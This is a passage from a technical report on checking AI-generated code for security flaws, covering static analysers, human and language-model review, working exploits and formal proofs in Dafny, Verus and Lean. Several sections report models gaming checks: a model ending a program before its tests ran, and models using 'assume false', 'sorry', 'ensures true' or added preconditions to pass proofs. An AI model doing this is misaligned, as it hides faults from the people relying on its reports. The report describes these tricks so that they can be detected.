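    return db.execute(query, ["%" + word + "%"]).fetchall()
```

The database now treats the search term as plain text, and the warning disappears. But the search still lists titles from every organisation, because the query lacks a second condition, `AND org_id = ?`, filled in with the user's own organisation. The search term takes the same harmless path to the database with or without that condition, so the analyser has no dangerous path to report. This is why CodeQL and Semgrep found none of the 30 access-control flaws in Duarte and colleagues' test.

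A team can add part of its own rule to the analyser, for example with a custom query that reports any use of `Document.query` outside the central `get_document` function. This would catch a forgotten export route, but not a route that calls `get_document` with the wrong permission.

Analysers also have trouble with checks that exist but don't work. A rule has to define which operations make data safe. If it counts any `startswith` comparison as a check on a path, the analyser accepts the path filter that let users into `files-private`. If it counts none, the analyser reports the corrected filter as well as the faulty one.

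### What analysers miss

*A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025) reported that CodeQL can miss more than 20% of the vulnerabilities in generated code, but the paper's data suggest that it misses far more. CodeQL rated almost all of the programs secure, while the analysers Bearer and Bandit gave scores about 25 percentage points lower. That gap reflects disagreement between the tools and excludes any vulnerabilities that all of them missed. The researchers also checked a small sample by hand, and 21 of the 42 programs in their results were vulnerable.

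| Reviewer | Vulnerable programs reported (of 21) | Secure programs wrongly reported (of 21) |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 2 | 0 |
| Bandit | 3 | 2 |
| Bearer | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B (language model) | 20 | 18 |
| Llama 3.3-70B (language model) | 21 | 21 |

CodeQL missed 19 of the 21 vulnerable programs. Llama flagged every program as vulnerable, so its perfect detection rate doesn't show that it can tell vulnerable programs from safe ones. Qwen reported that one program leaked secrets through its logs, although the program had no logging. The Llama and Qwen models are now old, and one small model wrote all the programs.

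Even the hand labels are partly a matter of judgement. In Dai and colleagues' main example of a miss, the task was to run a backup script that the caller names, and they label the function vulnerable because it doesn't check the script for malicious commands. That is a serious flaw if a stranger can choose the script, but if only an administrator can, the function is working as intended.

*Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) reports a newer and larger measurement. Two trained reviewers labelled 1,080 short programs written by GPT-4o. Each task was designed to provoke one type of weakness, and the reviewers looked only for that type. They found it in 39% of the programs. The last two columns and the bottom row of this table were calculated from the published figures.

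| Tool | Vulnerable programs reported | Reports that were right | Secure programs wrongly reported | Programs without a report that were vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 34% | 67% | 11% | 32% |
| Semgrep | 54% | 52% | 32% | 30% |
| Either tool | 58% | 50% | 37% | 30% |

A clean result from CodeQL lowered the chance that a program was vulnerable from 39% to 32%. Adding CodeQL to Semgrep raised the detection rate by only four percentage points, because Semgrep had already reported most of the vulnerable programs that CodeQL found.

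These tools almost never detect some weaknesses. When Morkonda and colleagues ran CodeQL on Python code from seven AI tools, it found no instances of six of the weakness types they were looking for, including missing authentication. It had no query for three of the six. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) gives a small example in which a program requests memory and uses it without checking that the request succeeded, and CodeQL doesn't report the missing check.

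Running more analysers also produces more irrelevant warnings. *SeRe* (2026) cites research in which a combination of tools detected more vulnerabilities, but 76% of the warnings were irrelevant. Analysers are still worth running because they apply the same rule to every file and the paths they trace are quick to check, but a report with no warnings is weak evidence that the code is secure.

### A human review that looks for what is absent

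A reviewer who reads a change from top to bottom judges the lines that are there, and a missing check isn't among them. Before starting to read, the reviewer therefore needs a list of what the code must refuse, which comes from three questions about the change.

1. What are the entry points? These include web addresses, but also file imports, scheduled jobs and messages from other servers.
2. What does the code have to decide at each one? It may depend on who is asking, which record they want and what state the record is in.
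3. What can fail or be missing? A field may be empty, a lookup may find nothing, or another server may not answer.

For every forbidden case on the list, the reviewer then finds the line that rejects it and checks that this line runs before the code does anything else. If there is no such line, the code has a fault.

Suppose the document server gets a new feature. The owner of a document can let a colleague edit it until a chosen date, and the server stores that permission as a `Grant`. An agent writes:

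```python
@app.post("/documents/<int:doc_id>/edit")
@login_required
def edit_document(doc_id):
    document = get_document(current_user, "read", doc_id)
    grant = Grant.query.filter_by(document_id=doc_id,
                                  user_id=current_user.id).first()
    if grant and grant.expires and grant.expires < now():
        abort(403)
    document.text = request.json["text"]
    db.session.commit()
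    return "", 204
```

The owner can edit the document, and so can a colleague with a current permission. The code rejects edits from a colleague whose permission has expired, so a test suite passes even if it checks for this.

| Who tries to edit | Line that refuses |
|---|---|
| Visitor | `@login_required` |
| User from another organisation | `get_document(...)` |
| Colleague whose permission has expired | `if grant and ...` |
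| Colleague who never had permission | **none** |
| Colleague whose permission has no end date | **none** |

Colleagues may read each other's documents, so `get_document` allows them access. If a colleague never received permission to edit, `grant` is `None`, the condition is false and the function saves the new text. Any member can therefore overwrite any document in the organisation. Because the code handles the unusual case of an expired permission, a reader may assume that it also handles the ordinary case of no permission.

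The corrected version replaces the `if` statement with one that starts from the general rule and refuses everyone it doesn't explicitly admit:

```python
    allowed = can(current_user, "edit", document)
    if grant and grant.expires and grant.expires >= now():
        allowed = True
    if not allowed:
        abort(403)
```

### Experiments with human reviewers

Early experiments compared developers writing code with and without an assistant. In 2023, Perry and colleagues found that those with an assistant introduced more security faults and were more likely to believe that their code was secure. Sandoval and colleagues found no significant difference in security between the two groups. Morkonda and colleagues note that Sandoval's tasks involved low-level C programming, so the result may not hold for other kinds of work.

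The gap between distrust and checking in Sonar's survey also appears when researchers watch people work. In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), most of the 14 participants rated their trust in AI tools between 4 and 7 out of 10, and several described vulnerabilities they had caught before. During the coding sessions, none mentioned security in their first prompt, and only two noticed a security problem that the task hadn't pointed out. With so few participants, the true share of people who would notice such a problem could be anywhere between about 2% and 43%.

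A good explanation can increase trust without making the code safer. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026), a study of developers working with and without Google's Gemini, 12 participants trusted Gemini's suggestions because the explanations were informative. One mentioned the comments Gemini had added to the code. A model can explain and comment `edit_document` as fluently with the fault as without it, so a reviewer should list the forbidden cases before reading the explanation.

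People don't seem to read code less carefully when they believe a language model wrote it. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) describes an experiment in which developers reviewed four Python files while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a language model. Participants read the labelled passages as thoroughly as the rest and spent longer on them. The experiment measured attention, though, and people can look at `edit_document` for a long time without noticing a missing condition.

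Reviewers pay little attention to security in ordinary code review. *SecureReviewer* (2025) cites an analysis of 430,000 review comments from open-source projects in which fewer than 1% concerned security defects. This figure doesn't show what share of flaws reviewers missed, because nobody knows how many the code contained. According to *SeRe*, reviewers often flagged problems such as resource leaks but missed SQL injection and cross-site scripting. Research on Chromium OS also identified fatigue and changes that mix several purposes as risks. A study of 3,126 projects found fewer vulnerabilities where reviews were more thorough, but the number of reviewers made little difference. A second approval may therefore add little if both reviewers skim the code.

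Review comments written by a language model may not help people find the most serious faults. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers received such comments. The experts found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones. They also saved no time and felt no more confident, and the comments drew their attention to the places the model had mentioned.

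None of these studies gives a general miss rate for security specialists reading generated code. The closest figure comes from the PolicySummarizer experiment, where about two in five participants who had only a policy's raw text missed part of what the policy exposed.

### How well current models find faults

Language models can reason about what a program is for, so they can find faults that an analyser has no path to trace. The most realistic test is in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, by Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026), two security engineers at Airbnb. It used the company's past vulnerabilities, which outside researchers, hired testers and Airbnb's own engineers had reported. All had reached production, so the checks at the time had missed them.

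In one version of the test, a model reviewed the change that introduced the flaw. In the other, it searched the whole program as it stood just before the repair. The model never saw a description of the flaw, and a second model judged whether acting on its findings would have prevented the problem. GPT-5.5 scored best on single changes and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on whole programs.

The researchers had another model study failures and improve the review instructions, and they warn that such instructions can fit the test cases too closely. They also left out flaws created over several changes, such as when one change adds disabled vulnerable code and a later one enables it. Those flaws are harder to find when reviewing one change at a time, so 57% is probably optimistic for everyday use.

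*DeepsecBench* (Ubl and Dodds, 2026), produced for the hosting company Vercel, set a harder task. The 50 files contained 231 known vulnerabilities, and GPT-5.6 Sol found 71 of them. 96.3% of its reports were judged correct, although a model judged any finding outside the known 231. Claude Opus 5 found 65 at its highest setting, with 88% of its reports judged correct. The previous version, Opus 4.8, found 13. Vercel sells access to these models and offers a scanning tool. It keeps the test program secret to stop models learning the answers, so outsiders can't check the results.

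Yang and colleagues tested models on bugs of every kind, not only security flaws. Each model reviewed a code change that had introduced a known bug, and succeeded if one of its five most important comments identified that bug.

| Test | What the model had to find | Best model | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, single changes | one flaw in each of 40 changes | GPT-5.5 | 57% |
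| Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, whole programs | one flaw in each of 49 program versions | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69% |
| Yang and colleagues, open-source code | one bug in each of 1,000 changes | Claude Opus 5 | 72% |
| Ubl and Dodds | 231 vulnerabilities in 50 files | GPT-5.6 Sol | 31% |

The last score is probably so low because the files contained between four and five flaws each, and a reviewer that stops after reporting one or two misses the rest. Duarte and colleagues saw the same behaviour in a model searching for access-control flaws. It found far more when their tool made it go through every route.

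The 95% ranges for the Airbnb scores are wide, at 42% to 72% for single changes and 56% to 81% for whole programs. These two scores and the one from Yang and colleagues count only what the models found, so they don't measure how many false alarms a developer would have to read.

Language models are quickly getting better at finding bugs in code review. In Yang and colleagues' test, the best score rose from 47.7% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 71.9% with Opus 5 in five months. Opus 5 caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the change was merged, but only 64.2% of those that people discovered later. The models therefore tend to miss the same bugs as human reviewers. They also did worse on large changes, on bugs that required understanding distant parts of the program, and on a company's private code, where scores dropped by up to 25.5%. Some errors occurred because the model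 relied on a misleading comment or description of the change.

### Reviewing one's own code

A developer may ask the model that wrote the code whether the code is secure. GPT-4o had criticised and improved each program before Firouzi and Ghafari labelled it, but 39% were still vulnerable. Specific criticism helped a little. When the model named a line or function and the change it needed, 64% of the programs were secure, compared with 56% when it gave general advice such as "use secure functions".

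A developer can also ask a model for the probability that a program is secure. If the model is well calibrated, about 80% of the programs it rates at 80% are secure. Siddiq and colleagues sorted programs into ten bands by the model's stated confidence. In each band, they took the difference between the average confidence and the share of programs that were actually secure. They then averaged these differences, giving more weight to bands with more programs, to get the calibration error. If a model gives 90% confidence to each of 100 programs and 40 of them are secure, the error is 0.5.

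| Model | Error, all programs | Error, programs that pass functional tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 0.41 | 0.29 |

The second column is the better guide to nearly correct code. The researchers asked each model how likely its code was to be secure if it worked, but then counted every program that didn't work as insecure, which makes the models look more overconfident than they were. Even among working programs, the stated confidence was off by 15 to 29 percentage points on average. In a harder test, the models had to patch known vulnerabilities in larger projects, and their confidence was off by about 50 percentage points for all three models, even when the patched project built successfully.

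Siddiq and colleagues suggest using a model's confidence only to decide which code a person should read first. Newer models may be better calibrated than the three they tested.

An author and a reviewer can share a mistake, just as an agent's code and its tests can. Suppose a model omits the ownership condition from `edit_document` on the assumption that every editor has a permission on file. If the same model reviews the function under that assumption, the expiry check looks complete. A different model may make the same assumption, since both learned from much of the same public code. A written list of forbidden cases gives the reviewer a direct way to test the assumption.

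The measurements fit this explanation but don't prove it. Firouzi and Ghafari didn't have a second model review the same programs, so some of the remaining flaws may simply have been hard to find. Using different models probably helps somewhat. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri found that one family of models was better at working out how an attacker could exploit an oddity in the code, while the other read more files and ran more targeted searches.

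### Asking for a working exploit

If a reviewer has to produce a working exploit, other people can run it instead of deciding whether to believe the reviewer's opinion. For `edit_document`, the exploit is a script that logs in as a colleague who lacks permission to edit, sends new text, and then opens the document from the owner's account. If the new text is there, the fault is real, however the reviewer found it. Running the exploit also reduces the effect of a blind spot shared by the code's author and the reviewer, because the server will save the text even if both believe that it won't.

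A language model's report on a security flaw can be convincing without being correct. Cheng (2026), in *Detect-Repair-Verify for Securing LLM-Generated Code*, asked ChatGPT-5 and GLM-5 each to explain and repair the same 26 security test failures from three versions of a course website. Every report contained a concrete repair plan, so the presence of a plan didn't distinguish good reports from bad ones. Only 16 of the 52 first repairs made the security test pass. The number rose to 40 after a second attempt, for which the models received the test results and more of the code. Because the models started from a failing test, the experiment doesn't show how well they discover flaws.

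Reviewing agents don't often run code unless their instructions require it. In Yang and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 5 ran code in 9.7% of its steps and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.9%. Both spent most of their other steps reading and searching.

An exploit is good evidence only if separate software runs it, as in P2Patch, on a fresh copy of the program that the agent can't change. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) describes a model that was being trained to make a set of tests pass and learned to end the program before the tests ran. An agent that controls both the attack and the report of its success could cheat in a similar way. The exploit should also fail against a corrected version of the program, which confirms that it depends on the fault in question.

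Finally, the effect has to break a rule. A script that shows a manager editing a colleague's document doesn't reveal a flaw if managers are allowed to do that. In Deng and colleagues' study of live applications, testing each suspected flaw on the running site removed most of the false alarms, but about 8% of the remaining findings left at least one of the two human reviewers unconvinced.

### What running attacks and expert reading each leave

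The best argument for relying on running the code is that it settles questions reviewers get wrong. The path filter's safety depends on what the web framework does to an encoded name before the function receives it. An expert may misremember this, but one request to the running server shows what happens. Yang and colleagues found that agents often failed to account for how an outside library behaves.

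But a failed attack is much weaker evidence about the code's security than a successful one. For example, P2Patch's attacking agent missed some attacks that still worked on the finished patches.

Some faults also give an attack nothing to show when somebody runs it:

- Vulnerable code that is switched off can't be attacked yet. In the case that Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri describe, the first change contains the fault and the second only turns it on. An expert can object to the first change, while an exploit works only after the second.
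- A weak method of storing passwords does no visible harm until somebody steals the database.
- An attack may depend on exact timing or on a second server that the test environment doesn't have.

An expert can find all of these by reading the code, and can also explain why a whole group of attacks is impossible, which no number of failed attacks can show. But expert reading depends on attention and on correct beliefs about the rest of the system. A tired reviewer could approve `edit_document`, and that approval would look the same as one based on a careful reading.

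Neither an exploit nor an expert's review can supply a missing rule. In the last row of the table for `edit_document`, a colleague's permission has no end date. An exploit can show that this colleague can edit the document, and an expert can point out that no line of the code prevents this. The corrected code blocks the edit, but whoever is responsible for the product has to decide whether an empty date should mean permanent permission or none.

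## Formal proof and what it leaves uncovered

A formal proof can show that a program meets its written specification on every possible input, but not that the specification is correct. If the programmer's mistake is also in the specification, the faulty code passes.

### Proving an access check

To prove a function correct, somebody first writes its contract, which consists of a precondition that must hold when other code calls the function and a postcondition that must hold when the function returns. The proof must show that every input that meets the precondition leads to a result that meets the postcondition. A separate program checks the proof and rejects it if any step is wrong, so it doesn't matter whether an expert or a language model wrote the proof.

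Dafny is a programming language with such a checker built in. According to *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026), it began at Microsoft Research, and Amazon now supports it. Here is a first attempt at the document server's organisation check:

```dafny
datatype Org = None | Number(n: int)

method CanRead(user: Org, document: Org) returns (granted: bool)
  ensures granted ==> user == document
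{
  granted := false;
}
```

The first line defines an organisation as either missing or a number. The `ensures` line is the postcondition, and `==>` means "implies", so the function may grant access only if the organisations match. Dafny accepts this program even though it refuses everybody, because a function that never grants access can't violate the postcondition.

A stronger postcondition uses `<==>`, which means "exactly when":

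```dafny
  ensures granted <==> user == document
{
  granted := user == document;
}
```

This postcondition rules out the function that always refuses. But the code is now the original faulty check, and Dafny accepts it because the postcondition repeats the code's mistake. `None == None` is true in Dafny, as it is in Python, so users without an organisation can still read every document that has no organisation, even though the proof is valid.

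The third version adds the missing condition to the specification and leaves the code alone:

```dafny
  ensures granted <==> user == document && user != None
{
  granted := user == document;
}
```

Dafny now rejects the program. To check it, Dafny replaces `granted` in the postcondition with the value that the code gives it. The result is a formula that has to be true for every user and document:

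(user == document) <==> (user == document && user != None)

As *MINIF2F-DAFNY* (2025) explains, Dafny uses an SMT solver to check whether any values make such a formula false, and the program passes only if there are none. Here the solver can set both organisations to `None`, which makes the left side true and the right side false. If the programmer adds `&& user != None` to the code as well, the two sides become identical and no counterexample exists.

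*How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) points out that a proof may fail even when the code is correct, either because the specification is wrong or because the tool couldn't find a proof that exists. The programmer should therefore look for a concrete counterexample before changing the code.

### Loops

When a user exports a list of documents, the server has to check every document on it. The list can have any length, so the proof checker can't try every case. Instead, the programmer supplies a loop invariant, a condition that holds before the loop starts and after each iteration.

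```dafny
predicate MayRead(user: Org, document: Org)
{
  user == document && user != None
}

method MayExport(user: Org, docs: seq<Org>) returns (ok: bool)
  ensures ok <==> forall i :: 0 <= i < |docs| ==> MayRead(user, docs[i])
{
  var n := 0;
  while n < |docs|
    invariant 0 <= n <= |docs|
    invariant forall i :: 0 <= i < n ==> MayRead(user, docs[i])
  {
    if !MayRead(user, docs[n]) { return false; }
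    n := n + 1;
  }
  return true;
}
```

`|docs|` is the number of documents, and `n` is the number that the loop has checked so far. The second invariant is that the user may read all of the first `n` documents. This is true at the start, when `n` is zero. If it is true before a round, it is still true afterwards, because the function stops at the first forbidden document. When the loop ends, `n` equals `|docs|`, so the user may read every document in the list.

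This argument holds for lists of every length. If the code checked only the first document, as some bulk actions do, Dafny could not prove that the second round preserves the invariant, so it would reject the program.

### How Dafny, Verus and Lean differ

Most recent work on machine-written proofs uses Dafny, Verus or Lean.

| | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language of the program | Dafny, which a compiler turns into Java, Python, C# and others | A subset of Rust | Lean, or another language after translation |
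| What the author supplies | Contracts, invariants and hints | The same, with more detail about memory and number sizes | The steps of the proof, with help from automated tactics |
| What finds the remaining steps | An SMT solver | An SMT solver | Mostly the author |
| What decides that a proof is valid | The solver, and the software that writes its formulas | The same | A small program called the kernel |

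Dafny is the easiest to start with. Verus suits teams that already use Rust and want to check code close to what they will run, so a proof has to deal with details such as a sum that may be too large to store. Lean takes the most work but leaves the least to trust. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a Lean proof is a file that anyone can recheck, whereas a pass from Verus is a solver's result that nobody can recheck outside Verus.

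### How a valid proof can mislead

**Callers may not meet the precondition.** An agent that can't remove a counterexample from the code can remove it from the contract:

```dafny
method CanRead(user: Org, document: Org) returns (granted: bool)
  requires user != None
  ensures granted <==> user == document && user != None
{
  granted := user == document;
}
```

`requires` introduces a precondition. Dafny accepts the faulty code again, because the precondition excludes the input that breaks it. Dafny also checks that every call to `CanRead` from Dafny code meets the precondition. But if the web server is ordinary Python, nothing stops it from passing `None`.

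A reviewer should list the preconditions of every function that unverified code can call. For each precondition, either the function should handle the excluded input, or the program should check the condition at runtime and refuse the request if the check fails. It also helps to write down one real call that meets all of a function's preconditions, because if they contradict each other, no such call exists and Dafny will accept any postcondition.

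**An assumption may remain in the proof.** While working on a proof, authors often tell the checker to take a step for granted, using `assume` in Dafny and Verus or `sorry` in Lean. Anything follows from a contradiction, so after `assume false` the checker accepts every claim. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found models that used both tricks. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) lists another way to cheat, replacing the postcondition with `ensures true`.

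These tricks are easy to detect automatically. Verus has a `--no-cheating` option that rejects them, and Lean can list every axiom that a proof depends on. Serbanuta and colleagues allowed only Lean's three standard axioms, required the theorem to match the original file byte for byte, and rechecked every proof in a fresh copy of the project. The code needs the same protection against changes. *Spec-Harness* (2026) warns that a model may silently change the program to fit the specification it wrote.

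**The specification may be weaker than the intent.** The checker can't detect this because it has nothing else to compare the specification with. A person can test the specification itself, by giving it inputs with right and wrong answers. It should accept the right answers and reject the wrong ones. This table does so for the three postconditions of `CanRead`:

| User | Document | Proposed answer | Is it right? | `granted ==> equal` | `granted <==> equal` | With `user != None` |
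|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | grant | yes | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| 7 | 7 | refuse | no | **accepts** | rejects | rejects |
| 7 | 8 | grant | no | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| 7 | 8 | refuse | yes | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| None | None | grant | no | **accepts** | **accepts** | rejects |
| None | None | refuse | yes | accepts | **rejects** | accepts |

The second row reveals the flaw in the first postcondition, and the last two rows reveal the flaw in the second. As with refusal tests, the right answers must come from the approved access table, not from the code.

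*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) tested specifications like this on a large scale. Its benchmark contains 1,006 programming-contest problems for Verus, with expert-reviewed specifications. The researchers turned 85% of the postconditions into programs and ran them on wrong answers, which exposed 60 incomplete ones, about 7% of those they could run. One was for a function that finds the first and last position of a number in a sorted list and returns −1 twice if the number isn't there. The postcondition accepted −9 and −8 as positions.

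A second method is to prove a separate fact about the specification, in words as different from it as possible:

```dafny
lemma NoOrganisationReadsNothing(document: Org)
  ensures !MayRead(None, document)
{ }
```

Dafny would reject this lemma if `MayRead` were only `user == document`. A lemma like this helps only if somebody thinks of the fact to prove, but a short sentence such as "a user without an organisation may read nothing" is much easier to check with a manager than a full specification.

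**Some properties lie outside the model.** A contract for `CanRead` doesn't cover how long the function takes. *AxDafny* (2026) describes an agent system that produced verified programs for 52 of 100 medium-difficulty contest problems. When the researchers translated these programs into Python and ran the contest's tests, six passed, 44 were too slow and two used too much memory. An attacker can exploit slow code to overload a server. A function that correctly compares a guess with a secret token can also leak the token if it takes longer when more of the guess is right.

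The proof also doesn't cover the configuration around the function, such as an export route that never calls `MayRead` or a database that accepts requests directly from the browser, so every route still needs its access tests.

Finally, the tools themselves may have faults. *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* (2025) notes that users have to trust the output of two substantial programs, Dafny's compiler and the component that generates formulas for the solver. The paper presents versions of both that have been proved correct, but only for a subset of the language. Other users can run their ordinary tests on the compiled program, which would reveal many compiler faults.

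### How well models write proofs

Bursuc and colleagues tested nine models in 2025 on what they call vericoding, where the model receives a formal specification and must write both the program and the proof. The success rates people usually quote, 82% for Dafny, 44% for Verus and 27% for Lean, count a task as solved if any of the nine models solved it. The best single models reached 68%, 31% and 18%. Most tasks needed fewer than 100 lines of code.

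The table compares these with results from 2026. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) uses whole software projects with many connected functions and counts a project as solved only if the agent proves every specification in it.

| Test | Tool and size | What the model writes | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues | Dafny, 2,334 tasks | Program and proof | 68% |
| | Verus, 2,166 tasks | Program and proof | 31% |
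| | Lean, 2,361 tasks | Program and proof | 18% |
| AlgoVeri (Zhao and colleagues) | Dafny, 77 textbook algorithms | Program and proof | 43% |
| | Verus, the same 77 | Program and proof | 25% |
| | Lean, the same 77 | Program and proof | 14% |
| *AxDafny* | Dafny, 100 medium contest problems | Program and proof | 52% |
| Xie and colleagues | Verus, 1,006 contest problems | Proof only, one attempt | 14% |
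| Serbanuta and colleagues | Verus, the 50 problems with the longest proofs | Proof only, up to ten attempts | 98% |
| | Lean, 1,325 theorems from 1,007 contest problems | Proof only, up to 40 checks | 100% |
| Ye and colleagues | Lean, 43 projects | Program and proof | 63% |

The 14% and 98% for Verus aren't directly comparable. The 14% covers the whole benchmark, while the 98% covers only the 50 problems with the longest published proofs. The second test also used a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5 instead of GPT-5.5, and allowed retries after a failed check. Opus 5.5 proved only 18 of the 50 problems on the first attempt. Its training data may also have included the published Verus proofs. Those proofs can't directly explain the Lean result, because nobody had written Lean proofs of these theorems before, but they might have supplied useful invariants.

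The Lean proofs were also cheap, at a median of $1.20 each. The whole set took about 35 hours and cost $1,792. For a short function that reverses the digits of a number, Opus 5.5 found the loop invariant and wrote about 150 lines of Lean in two minutes. A second run, in which the cheaper GPT-6 Luna tried each theorem first, had a recorded cost of $0.48 per proof. Serbanuta and colleagues build and sell this kind of verification, but their commercial interest matters less here than it would for a benchmark that relies on human judgement, because Lean's kernel checked the proofs.

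Larger projects are harder to verify. In Ye and colleagues' test, the best agent, GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting, proved 87% of the individual specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 projects. The specifications it couldn't prove usually depended on a shared invariant that it never found. Agents had 90 minutes per project, and the test didn't include the newest models, so current agents would probably do better. The unproved 13% could still hide a flaw that an attacker can use.

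### How often the specification is wrong

In most of these tests, the model received a specification that people had already written or checked. When GPT-5.5 wrote its own specifications for Xie and colleagues' problems, 57% were correct, compared with 98% of its ordinary programs. It produced a correct specification, program and proof together for only 7% of the problems.

People also write faulty specifications. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, had three agents work through CLEVER, a set of 161 short problems in Lean with human-written specifications. The agents and researchers found errors in 80 of them, and CLEVER's creators accepted every finding. In the original study, one of the 161 problems was solved from start to finish. The agents succeeded on up to 96% of the problems that had no such errors. They also wrote specifications that seemed valid for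 up to 99% of all the problems, though the agents themselves were the main judges of validity. The problems are fully described, unlike a request such as "let users read their organisation's documents".

Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions by hand. About 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had specifications that a model had translated badly from another language.

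A program can pass the checker with no useful specification. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, rebuilt an earlier system that writes Dafny programs and ran it with Claude Opus 4.7. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs for one set of problems, but 94.7% of those had no postcondition. For these programs, Dafny had checked only basic points, such as whether the program always finishes. The example in the system's prompt had no postcondition either, so the model may have copied its form. The result therefore doesn't show how often Opus 4.7 would leave out the postcondition if someone asked for one.

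The researchers' system rejects any program whose postcondition doesn't refer to a separate specification. Among its fully verified programs, 124 of 1,080 (11%) in one set and 229 of 1,545 (15%) in another still failed hidden tests. Weak specifications are a likely cause, but errors in translation or in the tests could explain some of the failures.

The closest evidence on the `None` mistake comes from *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), in which models wrote specifications for faulty programs. Most of the specifications correctly failed to verify. Among those that verified a faulty program, more than half had copied the program's mistake, and the rest were too weak. For GPT-5.5, the strongest model, the share that had copied the mistake was 82%. It is therefore safer to have the model write the specification from the requirements before it sees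 the code.

### Amazon's authorization engine

Amazon Web Services' central authorization engine applies customers' access policies to requests and handles a billion calls a second. Amazon rewrote it in Dafny and proved that the new version behaves like the old one, as *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* describes. *Towards AI-Assisted Synthesis of Verified Dafny Methods* (2024) reports that the code in production is Java that Dafny generates.

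Amazon had an unusually clear specification for the new engine, which was to make the same decisions as the old one. Customers had built their policies around those decisions, so any difference could have locked somebody out or let somebody in. But if the old engine made a wrong decision that nobody had noticed, a proof of identical behaviour would require the new one to make it too. The proof also doesn't show that customers wrote their policies correctly. If a policy grants access to `project-*` instead of `project-data/*`, the engine will apply it as written and let people read a payroll file whose path also starts with `project-`.

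The work needed many specialists. *Using Proof Dependencies to Manage Verification Projects* (2026) lists 39 authors for Amazon's paper on the project, including Rustan Leino, who created Dafny. A company can justify assigning that many specialists to a program that every customer depends on, but few programs are that important.

### Cedar

For the policy language Cedar, Amazon chose a method that leaves the production code in an ordinary programming language. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes how the developers first wrote a short, readable model of Cedar in Lean and proved that it has the properties they wanted, including that a `forbid` rule always overrides a `permit` rule. They wrote the production code separately in Rust, then compared it with the model by differential testing on random inputs. They used property-based tests where the model had no counterpart to part of the Rust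 code or the proof wasn't finished.

Both the proofs and the random tests found subtle bugs before release. *Cedar* (2024) reports that the developers also verified the component that translates policies into formulas for a solver, so a proof supports the policy comparisons described earlier as well.

The proof applies to the Lean model, and only testing connects the model to the Rust code. A fault in the Rust code can go undetected if the generator never produces an input that triggers it, as happened with the path filter when the generator left out `files-private`. The developers say they designed their generators carefully for this reason. The method also requires continuing work, because every change to the language means updating the model, its proofs and the Rust code.

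A small team can use this method for one important function. For the document server, the team could prove the rule in Dafny, compile it to Python, and compare it with the server's `can` function on every combination of role, action, owner and missing field. There are few enough combinations to test them all, so if the results always matched, the comparison would show that `can` follows the proven rule, barring faults in the tools.

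### Will cheap proofs make verification routine?

Bursuc and colleagues expect that they will, and imagine compilers that verify programs as a last step and a future in which people write only specifications. Progress since then on the cost of proofs supports them. At $1.20 per proof, one proof for each of the 220 routes in a typical web application would cost $264. Real routes would be harder to prove than contest problems, but even ten times that amount is small next to a developer's salary. Since the checker rejects wrong proofs, a team can use the cheapest model that succeeds without trusting it.

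Some tasks also come with a specification. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), agents made programs faster and proved that each new version was equivalent to the old one. As with Amazon's engine, the old program serves as the specification, so any flaws in it are part of the specification too.

The objection is that the proof was never the only laborious part. Somebody must still write 220 correct specifications, and half of the human-written ones in CLEVER were faulty. Most companies' rules exist partly in the code and partly in people's heads. Most existing software uses languages and libraries that these tools don't support. Serbanuta and colleagues had to rewrite parts of 27 contest problems before they could translate them. They say they don't yet know how well their results will carry over to customers' code, which has no specifications written in advance.

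The objection is strong for whole applications but weak for small components with stable rules. A team can state the rule for `can`, a path filter or a signature check in a few lines, test those lines against an approved table, and have a model prove the code for a few dollars. It is already reasonable to expect such a proof for a function that protects every customer's documents. The thousands of other lines in the application usually can't be proved this way because nobody can say what the code must never do.

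## Deciding whether the code can be released

Passing a check lowers the chance that code is insecure, but often by less than people expect. A second check lowers that chance much further only if it catches faults that the first one missed. The release decision therefore depends on how often such code is insecure before it is checked, and on whether the checks miss the same faults.

### What a passed check is worth

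Suppose an agent writes 1,000 working changes and 57% of them are insecure, the rate for the best agent on a deliberately hard set of tasks. Suppose a check catches 60% of the insecure changes and wrongly flags 5% of the secure ones. The check's two rates are illustrative, and measured rates vary widely between tools and reviewers.

Of the 570 insecure changes, the check flags 342 and passes 228. Of the 430 secure changes, it flags about 22 and passes about 408. So 228 of the about 636 changes that pass, or 36%, are insecure.

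A second check of the same quality, with errors independent of the first check's, would pass 40% of the 228 insecure changes and 95% of the 408 secure ones, leaving 91 and 388. The insecure share would fall from 36% to 19%. If the second check made exactly the same errors as the first, all 636 changes would pass again and the share would stay at 36%.

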